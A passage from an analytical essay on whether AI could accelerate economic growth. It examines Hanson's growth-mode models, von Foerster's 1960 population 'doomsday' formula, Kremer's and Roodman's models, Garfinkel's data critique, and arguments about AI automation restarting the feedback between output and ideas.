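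OpenAI's revenue gives some support to the faster view. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, later put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Few products have grown so fast from so large a base, and customers would not keep paying for something they found useless. But $70 billion is only about 0.2 per cent of American output, and some of it comes from abroad. Crafts estimates that income from steam engines was 2.2 per cent of Britain's national income in the decades before the First World War. Other AI companies add to the total, and users may gain much more than they pay, but AI would have to become a far larger part of the economy before its direct contribution to growth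 could match even that of steam.

Measuring the gap between coding activity and software releases could show within a few years which view is right. If AI can do the reorganising, releases should start to catch up soon, even in firms that have made no effort to change. If people have to do it, the gap should close slowly, and mainly in firms that have redesigned their work. Researchers could make the same comparison elsewhere, for example between legal documents drafted and cases closed.

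In answers to the Census Bureau's question, a firm where one manager drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that has handed its customer service over to AI. The share of working hours in which people use AI, or of tasks that agents finish without help, would measure adoption better. It would also help to compare output per worker in firms founded since 2023 and older firms in the same industry. A large and growing lead for the new firms would suggest that old habits are the main obstacle and that competition is removing it.

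Productivity growth of 2.7 per cent, even if it lasted, would not settle whether AI differs from earlier technologies, since American productivity grew faster than that for more than two decades after the Second World War. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept ten years of strong growth as a normal effect of a major technology. They would find it much harder to explain growth that passed 5 per cent and was still rising several years later, which neither electricity nor computers produced.

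## Did economic growth jump at a few moments in history?

Computers have not yet changed how fast the world economy grows, and most other famous inventions never did. But the growth rate has risen enormously over thousands of years, and Robin Hanson thinks it rose in a few jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided two million years of world product into growth modes, long periods with a roughly constant growth rate. He then used the size of past jumps to forecast another, after which the economy might double every two weeks.

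Hanson revised the paper several times and became more cautious. In the May 2000 edition, the source of the data, models and forecasts described here, he concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. In a later version, which Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he writes only that it "could see" one. In the abstract of the December 2000 edition, Hanson (2000), he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

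### Fifty-four estimates of world product

According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. He took most of his 54 estimates from Brad DeLong, who had combined world population figures with estimates of income per person. DeLong's figures for early periods rely on largely Malthusian assumptions, so they mainly reflect population size. Hanson expressed world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

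He replaced DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single forty-year-old source. Newer research, much of it genetic, suggested there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. He had only these two estimates for the first 99 per cent of the period.

The modern figures also contain a large adjustment. DeLong (1998) thought ordinary statistics missed much of the benefit of new kinds of goods, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" gave output per person an extra fourfold rise since 1800. Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. DeLong also published a series without the adjustment, which the research group AI Impacts chose for *Historical economic growth trends*. Hanson used the adjusted series, so growth in his industrial era is somewhat faster than official statistics would show.

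### Two ways to combine growth modes

In Hanson's first model, world product is the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose an economy's old activities produce 1,000 units a year and double every 1,000 years, while a new activity produces 1 unit and doubles every ten years. After 50 years the new activity produces only 32 units. After 100 years it produces 1,024, almost as much as the old activities. After 150 years it produces about 33,000, and the whole economy grows at nearly the new rate. The economy's growth rate has risen about a hundredfold, mostly within some sixty years, although the growth rate of each part has stayed the same.

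A sum of four such parts fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, and a sum of three fitted visibly worse. But the fourth part, which doubled every 58 years, had no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because the change from farming to industry had been slower than a simple sum allows.

His second model removes the extra part by letting the sharpness of each transition vary. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, world product is

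(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. When *a* is 1, it is an ordinary sum. When *a* is larger, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the change is sharper. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories.

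| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Becomes the largest part | Doubling time, adjustable model | Becomes the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The most surprising number in the table is industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, because world product was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The adjustable model explains the difference by placing us in the middle of a long transition. The growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, in which the new mode's weight is

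*w* = *y*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)

With Hanson's numbers, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths, and world growth would not reach 10 per cent a year until about 2240. Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time, which depends on the formula's shape.

The unnamed mode in the simple sum may be more meaningful than Hanson thought. It is the largest part of the sum from 1730 to 1903, which roughly matches the first of DeLong's two stages of industrialisation, and the 15-year mode roughly matches the second. If industrialisation came in two steps, the simple sum describes it better, and the economy may never reach the 6.3-year doubling time.

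Neither model works if we apply it literally to the distant past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that Hanson's equations imply that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. In the simple sum, the industrial part in AD 1000 would have been a billionth of a billionth of its size in 1903, far less than the output of one person. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that larger economies have more chances to discover one. Both ideas are reasonable, but we can't use the equations to locate the next threshold.

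### How fast would the next mode be?

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. In the adjustable model, the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of 246 from hunting to farming and by a factor of 144 from farming to industry, when it reached 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Another fall by a factor of 246 would shorten it to 1.3 weeks, and one by a factor of 144 would shorten it to 2.3 weeks.

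Hanson took a third comparison from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, so the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as brains had. A third jump of similar size makes the pattern look more regular, but only two of the three speed-ups are purely economic, and Hanson admitted that brain size does not translate directly into world product.

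| Past jump | Speed-up in the adjustable model | Next doubling time | Speed-up in the simple sum | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks | 148 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 267 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| The unnamed mode to industry | – | – | 4 | 4 years |

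Output that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. When a reader of Econlib (2008) asked what it would mean for the economy to double even once a month, the economist Arnold Kling replied that people would produce twice as much real stuff each month. He agreed that this was ridiculously fast by today's standards, but said the growth of the last 50 years would have seemed ridiculously fast in 1500. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the forecast only because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't show that such growth is physically possible. Hanson himself expected such growth to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

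The simple sum instead forecasts a doubling time of between 0.05 years, or about three weeks, and 4 years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, just short of the 20 per cent that Nordhaus required for an economic singularity. Yet the two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit the past almost equally well. The adjustable model's average error is 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the simple sum, and its total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller. This advantage is too small to justify preferring a forecast of two weeks to one of four years.

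The forecast also depends heavily on estimates of early population. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that about 4 million people were alive when farming began. DeLong now starts human history with only 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. If that number had grown to 4 million by 10,000 years ago, it would have doubled about every 7,500 years, and the farming economy would have grown only about eight times as fast. Shortening the 6.3-year doubling time by the same factor gives a next doubling time of nine months. Starting instead from DeLong's figure of 400,000 humans and close relatives 70,000 years ago gives about four months. In both cases, the early growth may have been a recovery from a temporary low.

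### When would it begin?

The dates for a new mode are even less certain than the speeds. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of world product. On that assumption, the adjustable model puts the end of the industrial mode in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. If we count only doublings of the industrial part after it becomes the largest, the dates are 2067, 2075 and 2120. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

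Hanson's early forecasts from different theories also disagreed. In June 1998, he announced the first version of his model in an email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and expected the next growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson 1998), he used a theory of investment to suggest that the fast mode was roughly a century and a half away.

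Growth statistics might give very little warning of a jump. In one illustration by Hanson, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value, for example from 4 per cent a year to 4.24 per cent. The year before, growth would have been less than 4.02 per cent, a change far too small to detect among ordinary booms and recessions. Yet by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040. If such a jump is possible, steady growth today is weak evidence that none will come in the next decade.

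Karnofsky, who thinks explosive growth this century is quite possible, writes in Cold Takes that he sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern. He still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. That seems right if we have to guess, but the possible dates and speeds vary so widely that the extrapolation should hardly affect anyone's plans.

### How well did the models predict later growth?

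Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much world product would grow by the year 2000. It actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, but the adjustable model predicted only 22-fold. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but its estimate of when industry would overtake the older mode was around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of timing.

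The years since 2000 also test the adjustable model, in which industry overtakes the earlier mode in 2020. The two modes then have equal weight, so total growth should be the average of their rates, 11 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent a year, or about 5.5 per cent. The same formula gives 5 per cent in 2000 and 5.7 per cent in 2026.

Actual growth was much slower. Roodman reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which means growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. The pandemic then shrank the world economy in 2020.

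Part of the gap could come from DeLong's adjustment for the benefit of new goods, which official statistics leave out. If that benefit kept growing at its earlier average pace, including it would raise actual growth to about 4.4 per cent a year, close to the simple sum but well short of the adjustable model.

| Growth in world product | Simple sum | Adjustable model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 35-fold | 22-fold | 37-fold |
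| 2000–2019 | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 2-fold, or about 2.3-fold with the adjustment |

To catch up with the adjustable model by 2026, world product would have had to double again in the seven years after 2019. That requires growth of about 10 per cent a year, or more than 7 per cent even with the adjustment, and actual growth was far lower. The adjustable model, which Hanson preferred and which gives the famous forecast of two weeks, therefore did worse in both tests.

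Both tests only check whether the models can predict growth within a mode that has already begun. To test how well the same method forecasts a new mode, we can ask what it would have predicted in 1700, using modern estimates of the past. The earlier speed-ups of 152 and 246 times would have cut farming's doubling time from 909 years to between four and six years. The world economy has never grown that fast. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting did, the next mode would have arrived around AD 3200, about 1,500 years too late. The method would have correctly predicted that growth could become far faster, but it would not have helped anyone prepare for the industrial revolution.

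### Hanson's 2008 version

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson presented the argument to engineers with simpler numbers. He used the observed doubling time of 15 years, which meant that industry grew about 60 times as fast as farming, and he estimated that farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting. If the next speed-up fell within that range, he wrote, the economy would double in "a week to a month".

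The arithmetic is wrong. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three to thirteen weeks. Starting from 6.3 years gives about one to five and a half weeks, which is close to his published range, so he may have combined numbers from his two models.

His date has a similar problem. He counted ten doublings so far in the industrial era, compared with nine for hunting and seven for farming, and said that we seem overdue for another jump. He expected the transition by around 2075 if industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. They could finish by 2075 if growth kept rising as the adjustable model requires, but the article describes growth as approaching a steady rate.

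According to the article, each earlier transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. If the next one were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold. These figures depend on the same assumed jump, so they would be very different if the new economy doubled every four years.

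### Why are language, writing and computers missing?

Language, writing and computers have no growth modes of their own in Hanson's models, which can show a change in the growth rate only if the data are detailed enough. However, Bentley and O'Brien's *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (2012) puts language first in its history of how people store and share information.

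Hanson's population estimates are too sparse to show whether language sped up growth. He has none between about 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and most proposed dates for the beginning of full language fall in that gap. Population rose from half a million to about 4 million over the period, which is three doublings. It could have grown steadily, doubling about every 250,000 years. It could also have stayed at half a million until 50,000 BC and then doubled every 13,000 years, nearly twenty times the steady rate. Both histories fit the estimates, so language could have caused a jump large enough to count as a new growth mode without it showing in the data.

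Writing's effect on growth is hard to separate from farming's. In the adjustable model, farming became the larger part of the economy in 4856 BC, about 1,500 years before the first written tablets, which is less than two doublings at the model's rate of one every 909 years. Most of the evidence for farming's growth rate therefore comes from a world in which some societies already had writing. AI Impacts found that world product doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. Early writing appeared near the end of that period, but so did large cities, and farming was still spreading. We can't tell from a single world total how much each contributed.

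The population estimates are also especially uncertain at this point. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), DeLong's reprint of his paper, most long-run estimates are close together, but one differs by a factor of about eight around 5000 BC. Hanson dates the transition to farming to almost exactly that time.

Even allowing for these objections, the data count against the claim that writing soon transformed growth. If writing had doubled the growth rate across the world by 3000 BC, output would have doubled about ten times by AD 1500 instead of about five, and the economy would have been about thirty times larger. Even rough data should show a difference that large if we knew the earlier growth rate well. The data cannot exclude a smaller effect, or a large one confined to the few societies where many people could read.

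The data are much better for computers than for language. Economists have yearly figures for the whole period in which computers spread, and world growth did not jump. Unlike the lack of a recorded jump for language, this is good evidence that computers had not started a new growth mode by 2019.

Computers may still have mattered a lot, because it can take new inventions just to keep growth steady. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson points out that growth tends to slow as inventors use up the easy ideas. If older technologies once added 4 percentage points to yearly growth but now add only 2, and computers add the other 2, growth stays at 4 per cent. The series then shows no new mode, even though the economy would be growing half as fast without computers.

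Computers could also be a new growth mode that is still too small to see, like the new activity that produced only 32 units after 50 years. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, much faster than world product. But he also observed that many processes grow faster than the economy for a time, and almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its speed and brings the rest of the economy up to it, and no one can identify it in advance from growth statistics.

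## Has growth instead accelerated smoothly, and can the data tell?

In Hanson's model, a few changes each moved the world to a much faster rate of growth. But growth may instead have sped up continuously as the world's population and economy got bigger. Farming, writing and steam would then be points on one accelerating curve, and no single invention would count as a singularity.

The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a curve of this kind before the First World War. In *The Education of Henry Adams* (1907), he estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Two years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he calculated when thought would reach its limit by supposing that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If a mechanical phase lasted the 300 years from 1600 to 1900,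 an electric phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in about 2025.

Adams's coal figures don't support his dates. Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches a limit on a particular date. The square-root rule also gives different answers in different units. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would last 5 years instead of 17.

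### The population formula that reached infinity

In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in Science in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had better data and a reason to expect acceleration. They pointed out that a fruit fly population in a bottle grows more slowly as it gets crowded because the flies compete. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might become better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster.

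Economists often sum up a similar idea as "more people, more ideas". Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea each year, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas. If each idea lets the land feed 1 per cent more people, and extra food becomes extra people, as in a Malthusian economy, a population twice as large also grows at twice the rate. In symbols, the growth rate of a population *N* is *cN*, where *c* is a constant. The population at time *t* is then

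*N* = 1 / (*c*(*T* − *t*))

where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a slightly more general formula to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia. They found

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The exponent is so close to 1 that the equation is almost exactly the simple version. The decimal date falls in mid-November 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the prediction was at least partly tongue-in-cheek.

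In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.8 billion people. In the middle of 2025, only 1.37 years remained, and the formula gives 131 billion.

| Middle of the year | Formula | United Nations estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
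| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The paper claimed that the trend was detectable centuries ago, and that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose October 2026 essay in Science is described in Nautilus, gives an example in which extrapolation fails. Somebody in 200 BC who extrapolated population growth from the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

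### When and why did the curve fail?

For three decades the formula predicted population well. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in Science. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it began falling behind in around 1993. The disagreement is trivial, because the formula and the United Nations estimates almost coincide in those years.

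But population growth had started to slow much earlier. Its rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, or at 2.1 per cent in 1968, according to Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy. The formula required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3 per cent in 1993. Between 1975 and 1990 the actual rate averaged 1.8 per cent. Population stayed close to the curve because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s, and the later shortfall took years to offset that. Anyone checking an accelerating trend should therefore look at the growth rate as well as the total.

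The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster had misunderstood where population growth comes from. Growth had risen mainly because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because families were having many more of them, and that gain has a limit. Suppose births add 4 per cent to the population each year, which is more than they did in 1960. If deaths fall from 3.8 to 1.5 per cent, growth rises from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent, but it can't exceed 4 per cent even if nobody dies. Von Foerster's formula required growth above 4 per cent from 2002 onwards.

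Birth rates then fell too, as people moved to cities, women gained more education and paid work, and contraception became easier to get. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, the date predicted in von Foerster's 1960 paper. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cited an Ars Technica report that population growth had not kept accelerating. The 1960 paper gave a margin of 5.5 years, so its date could still be as late as 2032. But moving the date to 2032 without changing the rest of the formula gives about 27 billion people in 2025, more than three times the actual number.

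Birchenall thinks that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook temporary conditions for permanent ones. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that Birchenall recommends the same caution about AI, whose rapid progress may be real but need not keep accelerating.

### Kremer's five natural experiments

The economist Michael Kremer gave "more people, more ideas" a fuller economic model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that output is proportional to *AN*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is the number of people. The exponent *a* is below 1 because more people have to share the same land. If income per person stays at subsistence, population is proportional to *A*<sup>1/(1 − *a*)</sup>. If *a* is two-thirds, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more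 people. In the model, technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it, so population growth speeds up.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that larger populations had generally grown faster until recent decades. A more general version of his model allows for the slowdown, because people in it have fewer children once they become rich enough.

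This comparison can't show that population caused the acceleration, since anything else that increased over the same period would fit equally well. Kremer found a better test. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated groups of people for about 10,000 years. If the groups began with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people, so they should have had more ideas and ended up more densely settled.

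| Region | Land area (square kilometres) | People per square kilometre around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 million | 0.4 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island, near Tasmania | 680 | 0 (the inhabitants had died out) |

The first three regions are in the predicted order, and the differences are very large. Tasmania is less clear, because the estimate of roughly 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact implies about 0.06 people per square kilometre, twice the density of the mainland, although the mainland is mostly dry.

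Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of wild plants and animals. Europe, Asia and Africa had wheat, rice, cattle and horses to domesticate, while Australia had few comparable species. Land area could therefore have raised density through better crops and livestock, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Kremer's test supports the idea that size helps, but not the more precise claim that growth rises in proportion to size.

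### Roodman's random histories

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but world product might not have. David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that he preferred output to population because it seemed a better measure of the capacity to innovate.

His model lets growth speed up as output rises and adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. After fitting it to the past, he used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories, each starting with an output of $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each). Output exploded before 3000 BC in one of the first twenty, but in others it still had not by AD 5000.

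Infinite output remained almost certain in Roodman's model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years on either side.

The model also provides some evidence against smooth acceleration. Roodman refitted it using only the data before each date and checked whether the next figure was surprising. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. So the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long trend suggests.

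The gap has widened since 2019. Roodman also drew a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, with output of $500 trillion in 2037. On that curve, output in 2026 is about $130 trillion. Reaching that level from the actual $74 trillion in 2019 would have required growth of more than 8 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy achieved.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, but he argues that the model is more than curve-fitting. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. In the next generation the economy can add four units to each input, giving it six of each. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The standard models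 taught to economics students avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich a society becomes.

Time lags would prevent real output from becoming infinite, since people need time to adopt an invention. Natural resources could matter more. When Roodman added them to another model, its economy took off, used them up and collapsed. He therefore takes the predicted infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could rise or fall sharply. He thinks AI is the most plausible way for the long pattern to continue, if it does.

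### Are the early figures good enough?

Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind these models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many scholars use, acknowledged the problem. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, they said they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky.

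A fairly small error in one population estimate can change whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, it doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, one and a half times their estimate, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

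The reasoning can also be circular. Someone who has to guess an ancient population may start from a theory of how populations grow, so a model that fits the guesses well may only reproduce that theory.

Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, some of which roughly estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. The better-grounded series conflicted at least weakly with steady acceleration. He concluded that a single large change in the centuries around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. If that is right, modern growth could have come from a rare combination of causes, and we have less reason to expect another acceleration.

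One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable, but thought that discarding them made less difference than Garfinkel supposed. Growth over that period was slower than steady acceleration would predict, so discarding the figures removes evidence against acceleration as well as for it. The commenter also argued that a series of separate steady growth rates needs more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Yet the series fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth kept speeding up.

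The same commenter distrusted the radiocarbon evidence because people who change how they live may leave more or fewer remains even if their population stays the same. This objection is sound, but it means the early record is even less reliable and doesn't support the case for a smooth curve.

Another commenter found it easier to believe in jumps because there are concrete stories about what caused them. The reply was that with too many such stories, growth starts to look continuous again. Many separate, gradual improvements to ploughs, ships and looms could add up to growth with no obvious jump.

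Statistical methods can date a break in growth only with the help of assumptions. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates the start of the industrial revolution to about 1700, after assuming that six "hard steps" were needed to reach it. The data show that growth is far faster now than it was in 1500, but they can't show whether it was accelerating over the 10,000 years before that, and a forecast date such as 2047 depends partly on that period.

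### Exponential curves and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for smooth acceleration using inventions instead of output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next one faster, which he called the law of accelerating returns, and he put the singularity in 2045. He took milestones such as the origin of life, farming and the computer from 15 lists, and plotted the gap between each milestone and the next against how long ago the first of the two occurred. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line.

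The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of those lists, rejected the conclusion in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a limit.

An exponential curve and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts in almost the same way but can never exceed 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31. After ten years they have reached 1,024 and 506, and the second will never double again. World population now looks like an S-curve. IBTimes UK cites a United Nations projection that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

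Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but said that a new one takes over when the old one stops improving. Computers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and to chips with many transistors, and the cost of computing kept falling. His account describes computing well up to the early twenty-first century, but another replacement may not always be ready.

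The milestones are weaker evidence. Historians know far more about recent inventions, so they may list the telephone, radio and television separately while treating hundreds of thousands of years of toolmaking as one event. A list drawn up in 1800 would probably also have shown milestones getting closer together towards its own time. Using 15 lists doesn't remove this bias if all the compilers shared it.

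### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Replacing one technology with another may also take more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treated the growth rate of productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's contribution to it. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the contribution per researcher had fallen 41-fold, so productivity was growing a little over half as fast. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

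On this evidence, even steady growth needs an ever larger research workforce. For most of history, better technology helped to enlarge that workforce by feeding more people, some of whom had new ideas. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, better technology raised incomes instead and no longer increased the number of possible inventors in the same way. Alexander (2019) called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled because of this change. Countries have since partly made up for it by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't rise forever.

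Falling research productivity also casts doubt on the older part of the curve. Bloom and colleagues estimated that when technology across the American economy becomes 1 per cent better, further proportional improvements become about 3 per cent harder. In Kremer's model with *a* at two-thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. The extra people would only just make up for the extra difficulty, and growth would stay roughly constant. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration if one of its main numbers is estimated from recent data. Modern American research may be a poor guide to how early farmers made discoveries, but whether the model predicts acceleration depends heavily on how quickly improvements get harder, which nobody can measure for the distant past.

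### Could AI workers restart the loop?

Alexander suggested that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas by turning money into researchers. A richer society doesn't automatically have more children, but it can build more machines. If those machines can do research, more output again leads to more ideas. He labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano (SSC Podcast, 2019).

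Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). If machines can do every job, they are both the equipment and the workforce. People can then keep output growing just by investing in more machines, as in Nordhaus's model. Ideas that raise what each machine produces make output grow faster.

This process would slow if research became harder, but it need not stop. If improvements become 3 per cent harder for each 1 per cent gain in technology, a human research workforce growing by 1 per cent a year can sustain technological progress of only about a third of a per cent a year. A machine workforce growing by 10 per cent a year can sustain progress of more than 3 per cent, which lets the workforce grow faster still. This argument doesn't depend on a reliable estimate of the population in AD 1, so Garfinkel's criticism of the data doesn't apply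 to it. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it plausible that growth would be about ten times as fast as today's if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of falling research productivity, is more cautious about how quickly growth will accelerate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which he wrote with Christopher Tonetti, models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and only 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. The tasks still left to people limit overall output, as testing and approval limit software development when AI speeds up only the coding.

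Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is correct if machines can do everything, and Jones and Tonetti's model is a better guide while they can't. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon machines will take over the last few human tasks. The long record of growth can't settle that, because no earlier technology came close to replacing people in every task.

Even if everything were automated, people would still choose how much output to put into building more machines, which the equations treat as fixed. Von Foerster's curve failed partly because parents chose to have fewer children, although they could have afforded more. Machine owners could similarly spend their income instead of reinvesting it, or governments could limit how many machines they build. Restraint would be harder for owners than it was for parents, because an owner who stopped investing would fall behind competitors who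 didn't.

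## Is technology that improves itself without precedent?

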